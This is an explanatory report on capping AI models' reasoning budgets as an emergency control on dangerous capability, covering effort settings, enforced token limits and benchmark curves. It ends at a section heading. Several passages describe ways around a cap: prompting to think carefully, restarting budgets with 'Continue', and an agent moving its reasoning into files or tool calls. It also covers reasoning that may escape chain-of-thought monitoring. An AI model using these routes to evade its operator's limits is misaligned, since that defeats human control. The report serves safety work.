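# Capping reasoning budgets to reduce the capability of deployed AI models

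## Why limiting a model's reasoning makes it less capable

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and produces them one at a time. The model adds each new token to the text so far, then runs again to produce the next. Every run takes computation, so the more tokens a task takes, the more computing power it uses (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Inference compute is the usual name for the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it.

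Inference compute also makes a model more capable. Even the most advanced models cannot solve a complex problem in a single run, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. Instead, the model writes down the result of a first step, which becomes part of its input, and starts the next step from there. Researchers call the text written before the answer a chain of thought and its tokens thinking tokens. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, likens the chain of thought to a scratchpad for keeping track of ideas.

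A model that must multiply 4,738 by 6,259 and answer at once has to commit to the first digits of the product before it has written any of the calculations they depend on. If it can write out its work, it can multiply 4,738 by 6,000, 200, 50 and 9 to get 28,428,000, 947,600, 236,900 and 42,642, then add these to get 29,655,142. Each step is easier than the whole problem. If the model has to stop writing after the second multiplication, it must estimate the rest.

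A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens, depending on the problem. It bills for these tokens but does not show them.

A model may do some of its reasoning without writing it out, and a limit on written tokens would not count that computation. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, calls the technique "recurrent depth", which generally means running the same layers of a model several times before it writes a token. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

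Many models now also work as agents. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how the model evaluates a prompt, calls tools such as a web search or a command line, receives the results, and repeats this loop until it has finished the task. An agent may repeat the loop a hundred times, reasoning as it goes, so it can use far more tokens on one task than a model uses in a single answer.

### What an operator can cap

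A reasoning cap is any limit that the operator, the company running the model as a service, places on the model's reasoning or on an agent's total spending in order to lower capability. The operator can use three settings to do this.

An effort setting is a named level that makes a model reason less or more, without fixing a number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for its current models, from low to max. OpenAI's levels run from none to max, although its GPT-6.2 models do not accept "none". Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and at low effort a Claude model still reasons about a hard enough problem, but more briefly. At lower levels the model also makes fewer and terser tool calls.

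In AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers the Claude models Amazon offers through its cloud, a thinking budget is the maximum number of tokens the developer allows a model to use for internal reasoning in a call.

A total token budget covers a whole task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one that counts thinking, tool calls, tool results and output together across the agent's loop. Effort governs how deeply the model reasons about each step, while the budget governs how much work it does in all. This budget is advisory, so an agent can overrun it. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) instead gave an agent an enforced budget of ten cents to write a brief on a software market. The platform paused the agent after it had made 11 tool calls and spent 12 cents, before it had written anything. Avilla then raised the cap to five dollars, and the agent resumed the task and finished it for a total of $1.83.

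A developer who builds on a model normally chooses the effort level and any budgets for each request, while the operator decides which levels exist and which one is the default. Users of finished products have less choice, and how much they have varies. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control* describes how OpenAI let paying ChatGPT subscribers choose how long GPT-5 Thinking reasoned, though OpenAI still set the default. BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason* lists the settings, which ranged from Light to Heavy. In April 2026, according to Nolan, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could change its effort level, but Pro subscribers using the desktop version of Claude or its sister product Cowork could not.

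A cap needs a limit that no request can override. Lowering the default is not enough, because anyone with access to the setting can raise it again. Such a limit should not be hard to build. Anthropic's service already returns an error when a developer tries to turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5, and a similar check could reject requests for too much reasoning.

### Why a cap suits an emergency

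Suppose an operator learns, a month after release, that its model can break into company networks in ways the pre-release tests missed. Retraining the model or building a filter for dangerous requests could provide a lasting fix, but either takes time and may not work on the first attempt. In the meantime, the operator can cap the model's reasoning. This changes a configuration setting but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so the operator can restore the old setting when the fix is ready. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar change made for speed rather than safety. The company lowered Claude Code's default effort on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April, without replacing the models.

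Switching to a weaker model also keeps a service running, but that model has different weights and behaves differently, and the operator must have it tested and ready. Shutting the service down is the surest way to stop its misuse, but it also ends all legitimate use.

Operators have already deliberately lowered the capability of a public model by means other than capping its reasoning. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards passed some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of agent tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those that the safeguards diverted. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the switch lowered performance.

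For requests about building highly capable AI, Anthropic at first kept using Fable 5 but secretly weakened it, with methods such as rewriting the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. *Behold Mythos!*, from the same newsletter, reports that Anthropic modified the practice after sharp criticism from developers and researchers. Much of the anger was about Anthropic not telling users, so a secret reasoning cap would probably draw similar criticism.

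### Ord's argument, and what follows from it

Making a model write less could make it weaker or only terser. Toby Ord (2025) gives the general argument that it makes the model weaker in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report on how AI regulation is affected when developers improve their systems by spending more on running them.

Ord writes that for years, progress followed the amount of computation used in pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Capability seemed to be fixed once a model was trained, and lawmakers wrote rules on that basis. The EU AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model, contradicted this view in September 2024. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and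 reward) before release, and separately with more computation on the question at hand. What a system can do therefore depends on how much computation is used at deployment as well as in training.

Ord puts a rough exchange rate on this. Ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. An earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns the rate into a rule of thumb, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

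effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times its usual inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. Its performance would match that of a model well above the European threshold for training compute, even though its own training compute is below that threshold.

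Ord was concerned with people using more inference compute, and the case for reasoning caps applies the same rule to using less. Cutting the inference compute on a task to a tenth should make the model perform like one with about a fifth of the pre-training compute (10^0.7 is close to 5). Cutting it to a hundredth should make it perform like one with about a twenty-fifth. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, so a tenfold cut in inference compute would undo roughly one year of that growth.

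The earlier essay also gives a formula for the computation an operator spends on deployment, which is roughly d × N × I, where d is the number of questions, N the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and I the number of tokens per answer. A reasoning cap lowers I, a smaller model lowers N, and shutdown sets d to zero.

This arithmetic is only a first guess, mostly for reasons Ord gives. Gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and a cut on the flat part of the curve does not reduce capability. Anthropic's advice on Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern: the model gets most of the capability gain by high effort, and the levels above that add unevenly. Capping such a model at "high" therefore does very little to reduce its capability. The exchange rate also varies by task. According to Ord, extra inference helps most when solutions can be checked objectively,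 as in some mathematics and programming, and on work that humans do methodically or that takes them a long time. A developer might use a thousand times more inference on a deep mathematics problem than on an intuitive question, and a cap would affect the two just as unequally.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, is a cleaner demonstration. It used a trained network to judge positions and propose moves, and a search that called this network thousands of times to explore possible continuations. Ord reports that the finished program had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 5,185. The same network without search was rated 3,055, which is still the level of a human professional. By the Elo formula, the version without search would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full one.

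### Three tests for the lever

In an emergency, a reasoning cap has to lower a model's dangerous capability far enough that it can no longer do the harmful thing. Even a large reduction may not be enough if the model is highly capable to begin with, and training keeps making models more capable. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Fable 5 at its lower effort settings often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh", the second-highest level. If those earlier models were already good enough for the misuse in question, Fable 5 may still be capable of it when turned down to "low".

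A cap must also leave routine use largely intact, or it has little advantage over shutting the service down. It should therefore be selective, meaning that it reduces success on dangerous tasks more than on routine ones. Ord's account of which tasks gain most from inference suggests a cap could be somewhat selective, since routine tasks such as sorting messages or looking up a fact need little reasoning. But the account also implies that a cap would hinder long, checkable programming work, which includes much of what paying customers do as well as writing attack software.

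A cap also has to withstand attempts by people or agents to get around it, and the people an operator most wants to stop may have the strongest motive to try. Ord points out that someone who wants only a few results, such as the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, can afford to spend very heavily on each. Ordinary features already provide ways around a cap. Anthropic advises developers who must keep Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort to add an instruction to think carefully, which recovers some of the reasoning that the setting removes. Under Anthropic's task budgets, a new message containing only the word "Continue" starts a fresh allowance. An agent could get a similar effect by writing its reasoning in files or tool calls, which a limit on thinking tokens does not count. An operator also cannot cap a copy of the weights that runs on someone else's machines.

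## How effort settings and token limits control reasoning

An operator who lowers an effort setting relies on the model to reason less. With a token limit, the server counts reasoning tokens and stops the reasoning when it reaches the limit. Both methods reduce the average amount of reasoning, but only the limit guarantees a maximum for every answer. The difference matters most on hard requests, where a model tends to reason longest.

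### How a model learns effort levels

An effort level usually reaches the model as a few words in its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, receive a line in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) that states the reasoning effort as low, medium or high. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, presumes that OpenAI's commercial models work similarly, though the company has not published the details. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* confirms that the effort level becomes part of the prompt for Claude models.

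The words have their full effect only on a model trained to respond to them. Developers can show the model example answers, pairing "low" with short chains of thought and "high" with long ones. They can also use reinforcement learning and make the reward depend on length. Inkling, a model from the company Thinking Machines Lab, receives an effort value between 0 and 1, and during its training every token it generated cost it some reward. The company has not disclosed the formula, but Raschka's account suggests something like this:

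reward = score for the answer − λ(e) × number of tokens

Here e is the effort value and λ(e) is the penalty per token, which rises as effort falls. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 before the penalty, and the penalty per token is 0.0001 at high effort and 0.001 at low effort. A correct answer that takes 800 tokens then scores 0.92 at high effort but only 0.2 at low effort, so the model learns to finish sooner at low effort.

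Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, gave each training problem a token budget. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response normally received a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, but any response that ran over the budget received −1. Moonshot trained a max-effort version with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to produce high- and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine versions.

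Developers can also train a model to be brief without giving it levels to choose from. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) gave a small model a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and exp(−αz) for a correct one, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than average and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.5, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 1.65, and one that is one standard deviation longer earns 0.61. The model used 41.8% fewer tokens after this training stage than before it. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) cite another example, L1, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck's method for controlling how long a model reasons through reinforcement learning.

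This training makes short reasoning more likely but doesn't enforce a limit, so a hard problem can still produce a long chain of thought. The operator can also choose only from the effort levels that training produced. Adding a lower level requires more training, which is slow. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warns that such training may also change the model's behaviour, including its safety, in unexpected ways.

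### How much an effort setting changes

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning task, from arithmetic to judgments about causes. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of thinking tokens at every effort level. The number varied more on tasks that needed longer reasoning, such as checking whether statements were consistent, but it still varied much less between effort levels than between tasks.

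The setting also barely affected how the models divided their tokens between tasks. Hu and Wang found that the average token count for each type of task had a correlation of about 0.89 with the time people took to solve it, at all three effort levels. They conclude that training fixes how much reasoning each problem gets, and that the effort setting acts as an upper limit without steering the reasoning from moment to moment.

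The "upper limit" is their interpretation of these averages. They did not find a token count that the models never exceeded, and OpenAI does not specify a target length for any gpt-oss level. Effort has a clearer effect on harder questions. Carlon and colleagues tested the same two models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They paired a low- or medium-effort run with a high-effort run on the same question. In 13.5% to 73.7% of pairs, depending on the model, test and level, the lower-effort run had finished after 512 thinking tokens while the high-effort run was still going.

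These results are consistent with each other if lowering the effort setting mainly shortens reasoning that would otherwise be long. A simple sum takes few thinking tokens at any setting, so lowering the effort saves few tokens. An operator therefore cannot assume that "low" cuts reasoning by a fixed proportion, and has to measure the change on the tasks it is worried about.

### When the model chooses how long to reason

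Most current commercial models also adjust how much they reason to suit the request, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. A Claude model may answer a simple factual question without using thinking tokens and reason at length about a difficult bug. The effort level affects how likely the model is to think and how deeply, but no level guarantees that it will think on a given request. For example, the model may skip thinking after a tool returns a result, even at the two highest levels. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer.

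Locking the effort level at "low" does not fix the amount of reasoning, because users' prompts also affect it. An instruction to think carefully can recover some of the reasoning that low effort removes, as the previous section noted, and Anthropic tells developers that the instruction "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages thinking.

Of these controls, only the max_tokens parameter sets a firm limit. It caps the combined length of Claude's thinking and visible text in a response. However, the limit applies to each request separately, so it doesn't cap the total across the many requests that a tool-calling agent makes during a task.

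### Asking for less reasoning

The simplest control is an instruction such as "use at most 256 tokens to think". It needs no special training or changes to the server, but models follow it poorly.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested such requests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using two open-weight models from the Qwen3 family. Qwen3-8B used far more thinking tokens than a tight budget allowed and fewer than a loose one allowed:

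| Thinking tokens requested | Average used by Qwen3-8B | Average used by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 (69% over) | 397 (55% over) |
| 512 | 667 (30% over) | 479 (6% under) |
| 1,024 | 735 (28% under) | 565 (45% under) |

At the tightest budget, Qwen3-8B exceeded the limit on 82.5% of problems. Quadrupling the requested budget did make the model's reasoning about 1.7 times as long, but each model stayed fairly close to the length the problems seemed to require, and its accuracy hardly changed.

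Token limits stated in the prompt had even less effect on harder questions. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that asked for concise reasoning and stated a limit of between 512 and 16,384 tokens. The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA Diamond, median reasoning length was about 3,740 tokens with the smallest limit and 3,925 with the largest, which was 32 times higher. The model stayed within the smallest limit on only 1.9% of these questions.

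The researchers also looked for the announced limit in the model's internal activity. At the end of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify the limit from this activity with about 90% accuracy or better. Once reasoning began, the classifier mostly did no better than chance. The information had faded from the activity they examined, which may help explain why the limit had so little influence.

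### Cutting reasoning off at a fixed length

To enforce a limit, the server has to intervene while the model is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model uses those scores to pick the next token. Reasoning models normally mark the end of their chain of thought with a special token. The server can count thinking tokens and, when the count reaches the budget B, set the score of every token except the end-of-thinking token to minus infinity. Those tokens then have zero probability, so the model has to end its thinking and begin its answer.

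Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, used this method. In simplified form:

```
thinking = true
used = 0

repeat:
    scores = model(text so far)
    if thinking and used >= B:
        set every score except END_OF_THINKING to minus infinity
    next = choose a token according to scores
    add next to the text
    if next is END_OF_THINKING:
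        thinking = false
    else if thinking:
        used = used + 1
until next is END_OF_ANSWER
```

The counter starts in thinking mode because the prompt for this model already contains the marker that opens the thinking section. Software that waited for the model to write that marker would never start counting. If the model finishes reasoning before reaching B, the limit has no effect.

A limit can also end reasoning that would otherwise keep going. Without a thinking budget, the 7-billion-parameter model that Oladri and colleagues tested was still reasoning after 10,000 tokens on 87 of 200 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. This may be less common in the largest models. The researchers cite earlier work showing that small models trained to imitate a larger one get stuck in loops much more often than the larger model does.

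Some models handle having their reasoning cut off better than others. NVIDIA prepared Nemotron 3 Ultra for hard limits by cutting chains of thought at random points and training the model to still give the original final answer. According to Raschka, Qwen3's developers reported that their model could answer from interrupted reasoning without specific training. Qwen3 also has a switch that amounts to a budget of zero. To skip reasoning, the server starts the response with an empty thinking section, and the model goes straight to its answer.

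### What a truncated answer looks like

The result depends on whether the server limits the thinking or the whole response. In the multiplication from the previous section, 4,738 × 6,259, the model might run out of tokens after working out 4,738 × 6,000 and 4,738 × 200.

A limit on the whole response stops generation when the response reaches it. If the working is hidden, the user sees nothing. With a limit on thinking, the server closes the thinking section and the model still answers. The model might add its two partial results and give 29,375,600, which is 279,542 too low because it never multiplied by the remaining 59. It might also estimate the missing part and come closer. Either way, the user gets a complete answer with no sign that the reasoning was cut short.

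In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on and a total limit of 256 tokens spent, on average, all 256 on reasoning and none on an answer. Its accuracy was 8.4%. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns developers that a response may reach its output limit before any visible text appears. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting to experiment.

For an operator imposing a cap on many users, limiting only thinking is usually better than limiting total output. It leaves room for an answer, so easy requests can still succeed. A tight limit on total output also cuts off long tasks that may need little reasoning, such as translating a document.

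A model can keep reasoning after the server closes its thinking section. Tarunokusumo and Cunha found that a small model sometimes kept correcting itself after the server had prompted it for a final answer, until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence. The server therefore also needs to limit the length of the answer, although the model can still do some reasoning within that limit.

### A gentler way to meet a budget

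A sudden cut can interrupt a useful line of thought. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by steering the model towards a budget from the start. They trained a small second model to predict how much reasoning remained, and used its predictions to adjust the main model's choice of words:

new probability of a token ∝ original probability × chance of finishing within the budget after that token

Suppose the main model would begin its next paragraph with "Wait" 60% of the time and "So" 40% of the time. "Wait" often introduces more checking, so the predictor might estimate a 10% chance of finishing in time after "Wait" and a 60% chance after "So". Multiplying each word's two probabilities gives 0.06 for "Wait" and 0.24 for "So". Rescaled to add up to one, these become 20% and 80%, so the model is now much more likely to move towards a conclusion.

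The method preserved more accuracy than a sudden cut at similar average lengths. This makes it more useful for saving money than for making a model less capable. It also only makes the model more likely to stay within its budget, so the model could still exceed that budget unless the operator added a hard limit.

### Do answers arrive earlier, or does the model only stop sooner?

A model that reasons for less time might have learned to reach good answers faster, or it might just be stopping earlier. Which of these is true affects how much capability a cap removes. If low effort made each thinking token more productive, the model could reason much less and lose little capability.

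Carlon and colleagues tested this by running the same question under two settings and comparing the runs at the same number of thinking tokens. If a run had already finished, they kept its answer. Otherwise, they cut off its reasoning and checked which multiple-choice option the model scored highest.

Lower effort mainly made the gpt-oss models stop sooner. When runs were compared at the point where the lower-effort run had stopped by itself, low and medium effort were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than high effort. This comparison favours the lower-effort run because its stopping point sets the cutoff, so the gap does not by itself show faster reasoning. When all runs were compared at 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort advantage came from questions where that run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Where both were still reasoning, the differences were small and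 went in both directions. High effort could also be more accurate when allowed to finish.

Telling Qwen3-14B its token limit did not consistently improve its answers at matched lengths. Asking it to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer worked better, raising its accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing earlier, but the model was also 2.7 points more accurate when the runs with and without the instruction were both unfinished, so the instruction seems to have changed the reasoning itself. By 2,048 tokens the gain was only one point and may have been due to chance.

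With a 512-token limit, the gpt-oss models were 2.8 to 19 points more accurate at low or medium effort than at high effort, because they were more likely to have reached an answer before the limit cut them off. Lowering the effort setting under a tight token limit could therefore restore some of the capability that the limit removes. A user might recover a little more by asking for an early answer. An operator that plans to combine the two controls should test them together.

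### What the main providers offer

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let developers choose from named levels of reasoning. The table shows the settings for some of their models, taken from Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* as of November, and Google's documentation as of September.

| Model | Levels | Default | Can the developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
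| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, with "none" |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium | No |
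| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | high | No |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and the same five levels as GPT-6.1 Sol. Some older Gemini 3 models also have a "minimal" level, but Google warns that they may still reason a little on complex tasks.

The same effort level can produce different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic says that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5, and advises developers to repeat their tests when they switch. An operator that found "low" to be safe for one model would need to test it again on the next.

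All three companies describe these levels as guidance. OpenAI says that effort "guides" how much a model thinks and that its models also adapt to the difficulty of the task. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* calls the levels relative guidelines and says they do not guarantee a number of tokens. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models accept a numerical thinking budget, but Google says a model may use more or fewer tokens than specified.

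### Which controls an operator can enforce

Only controls that the server applies itself are enforceable. The server can stop a response at a fixed number of tokens, close the thinking section when it reaches a set budget, or start the response with an empty thinking section. These limits apply regardless of what the user asks for or how hard the problem is.

Effort levels, length-controlled training, adaptive thinking and requests for brevity influence how much a model reasons, but they cannot guarantee that it will stay within a set amount on a dangerous request. Neither can numerical budgets that the model merely takes into account, so an operator has to check how a "thinking budget" works before relying on it. All these controls can still lower capability, and they avoid many of the broken answers that a hard limit causes.

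Developers who use the newest Claude models have a hard limit on total output but not on thinking alone. Anthropic could add a rule like the one above without retraining the model, because it runs the model itself and controls the software that selects each token. It would need to test how well the model answers after an interruption, and to choose B based on how quickly the model's success rate falls as its reasoning gets shorter.

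## How much accuracy a single answer loses when its reasoning is cut

To choose a thinking budget, an operator needs to know how well the model performs at each budget. A capability curve shows this by plotting the model's success rate against the number of tokens it may use. The simplest curves come from questions that a model answers in one call, without tools or a later turn in which it could make up for lost reasoning.

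### A worked example

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, measured such a curve while testing ways to compress reasoning models. Their uncompressed baseline was Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with thinking budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. If the model reached the budget while still thinking, they stopped it and asked for an answer. In a final run, they let it write up to 32,000 tokens and did not force an answer.

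| Thinking budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Points lost | Correct answers lost, out of 451 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 16.0 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 77.0% | 13.2 | 66 |
| 4,000 | 82.4% | 7.8 | 39 |
| 8,000 | 86.0% | 4.2 | 21 |
| 16,000 | 90.0% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 32,000, answer not forced | 90.2% | – | – |

A cap of 16,000 tokens barely reduces accuracy, because accuracy has already leveled off by that point. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the model still solves 371 problems, or 82% as many as in the final run.

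The tightest cap raises the number of wrong answers from 49 to 129, so a user who trusts the model without checking would get 2.6 times as many errors. A user who can recognise a correct answer would notice the cap much less, because almost three quarters of first attempts are still correct.

### Why the curve has this shape

Suppose that each problem has a minimum sufficient budget, the smallest number of thinking tokens with which the model gets it right. Then:

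accuracy at budget B ≈ number of problems that need at most B tokens ÷ number of all problems

A model given five problems might need 200, 600, 1,500 and 6,000 reasoning tokens to solve four of them, and be unable to solve the fifth at any length. Its accuracy would be 40% with a budget of 1,000 tokens, 60% with 2,000, and 80% with 8,000 or more.

Qwen3-1.7B can solve 371 of the 500 problems with at most 1,000 tokens. Another 14 need between 1,000 and 2,000, 27 need between 2,000 and 4,000, 18 need between 4,000 and 8,000, and 20 need between 8,000 and 16,000. One more needs over 16,000, and 49 remain unsolved. A cap loses only the problems that need more tokens than it allows, so lowering it reduces accuracy fastest in ranges where many problems have their minimum. The same cap can therefore have no effect on accuracy for one set of questions and reduce it greatly for another.

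This is an approximation, because the same problem may take 900 tokens in one attempt and 1,400 in the next. A model that has to answer early can also guess, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Some answers may even change from right to wrong as the budget grows, so the counts above are net changes.

Oladri and colleagues define the "minimum sufficient budget" for a whole test as the smallest budget at which a model reaches 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays at or above that level with every larger budget. By this standard Qwen3-1.7B needs 8,000 tokens on MATH-500, the smallest budget in the table at which its accuracy reaches 85.7%, or 95% of its uncapped 90.2%.

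Their own experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. They ran it on 200 problems from each of three mathematics tests, capping its thinking at 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. In the "uncapped" runs, the only limit was 10,000 tokens in total.

| Test | Uncapped accuracy | Minimum sufficient budget | 95% confidence interval |
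|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 74.0% | 256 tokens | 256 to 512 |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 62.5% | 256 tokens | 256 to 4,096 |
| AIME (harder competition) | 59.5% | none found | – |

Oladri and colleagues conclude that 256 tokens of thinking are enough for routine mathematics. The evidence is fairly good for grade-school problems, so a cap tight enough to reduce accuracy on other tasks would hardly affect these.

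The MATH-500 result is harder to accept, because a budget four times as large lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on the same test by 16 points. The sample was small, and the confidence interval includes the scores at every budget they tried. The DeepSeek model's uncapped score was also surprisingly low, at 62.5%, compared with 90.2% for a Qwen model with about a quarter as many parameters. If something stopped the DeepSeek model from benefiting from long reasoning, a short budget would look sufficient only because the long one worked badly. They always picked the highest-scoring token, which may have contributed. DeepSeek advises against doing this with these models because it can cause repetition. Their budget also limited only the thinking, so the model could have continued its calculations in the visible answer.

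In the 87 AIME runs that never finished, only 11.5% of the answers were right. In the other 113, the model stopped by itself after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% were right. The gap was wider on the 30 problems from the 2025 competition, which took place after the model's training data ended. The model correctly answered all 11 problems it finished and none of the other 19.

Capping reasoning at 4,096 tokens did remove some capability on AIME. By Oladri and colleagues' definition of a sufficient budget, accuracy at that cap must have been below 56.5%, or the budget would have qualified. They attribute the lack of a sufficient budget to the endless runs and argue that more tokens would not help those runs, but the same runs also lower the uncapped score. Finished runs supplied 109 of the 119 correct answers and averaged 4,100 tokens, so many of them would not fit into a budget of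 1,000.

### When a short budget is worse than no thinking

If a cap only removed the problems that need more tokens, accuracy would fall steadily towards the level the model reaches with thinking switched off. It can fall below that level. Skywork-R1V3 is an open-weight model with 38 billion parameters that reasons about images as well as text. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives its accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures and diagrams:

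| Setting | Accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|
| Thinking off | 68.9% |
| At most 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
| At most 2,000 tokens | 67.7% |
| At most 4,000 tokens | 72.3% |
| At most 8,000 tokens | 75.2% |
| At most 16,000 tokens | 76.0% |

With thinking off, the model wrote only 263 tokens per answer on average, yet it beat the version that could use 1,024 by 7.3 points. A simple formula explains how this can happen:

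accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy when finished + share cut off × accuracy when cut off

Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of answers fit within the limit and 80% of those are right, but only 20% of the interrupted ones are. Overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, which is close to the measured result. A model that skips thinking writes a short answer and usually finishes it, so it avoids the large drop in accuracy from being interrupted.

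Skywork's limit covered everything the model generated, so reasoning can use up the limit before the model answers, as happened in Verma's tests. A limit on reasoning alone would probably reduce accuracy less.

A cap can reduce accuracy even when it is well above the average length of an answer. Skywork-R1V3 used an average of 1,272 tokens per question at its normal setting, but a limit of 4,000, about three times as much, still lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points. The cap affected the minority of questions that took far more tokens than the average.

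Skywork also tried a softer restriction, which left thinking on but prevented the model from writing rechecking words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The average length fell by 18%, to 1,040 tokens, and accuracy fell to 74.1%. That accuracy is 12.5 points higher than under the hard limit of 1,024 tokens, although the average length was close to that limit. The word restriction shortened answers a little but still let hard questions run long.

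A reasoning cap is less effective if users can switch to a setting that scores higher. Skywork-R1V3 answers 61.6% of these questions correctly when capped at 1,024 tokens and 68.9% with thinking switched off, so a service that caps it but lets users switch thinking off still gives them 68.9% accuracy. Operators should measure every setting that remains available and judge the cap by the most accurate one.

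### When more thinking lowers accuracy

A longer budget can also make answers worse. Sukthanker and Cameron tested compressed models, including a version of Qwen3-1.7B that stores most of its weights in about two bits each instead of 16. This version scored 36.6% on MATH-500 with 4,000 thinking tokens and 28.8% with 16,000. When they let it write up to 32,000 tokens and did not force an answer, it scored 26.6%.

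In a separate set of runs with the 32,000-token limit, this model finished its reasoning only 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the uncompressed original. Interrupting it at 4,000 tokens and forcing an answer therefore raised its accuracy by ten points over letting it continue, so capping a model with this fault would make it more capable.

The largest models, too, do not always perform best at their highest effort setting. According to a correction Anthropic made to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best at "high" effort on Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated business. The card had originally listed "max" as the best level.

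How far accuracy keeps rising with more reasoning depends partly on training. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways, each with up to 24,000 thinking tokens. One version wrote a single continuous chain of thought. The other worked in chunks of 8,000 tokens, and after each chunk the software deleted everything except the question and the last few thousand tokens of reasoning. When allowed more than 24,000 tokens at test time, the first version levelled off, while the chunked version continued to improve.

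They then trained the chunked version to think for up to 96,000 tokens. It reached 49% on the 2024 AIME, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens. A cap of 16,000 tokens, which barely lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH-500, would interrupt a typical solution from this model. Token budgets, like effort levels, therefore need testing on each model, even when models are about the same size.

### Current models at each effort level

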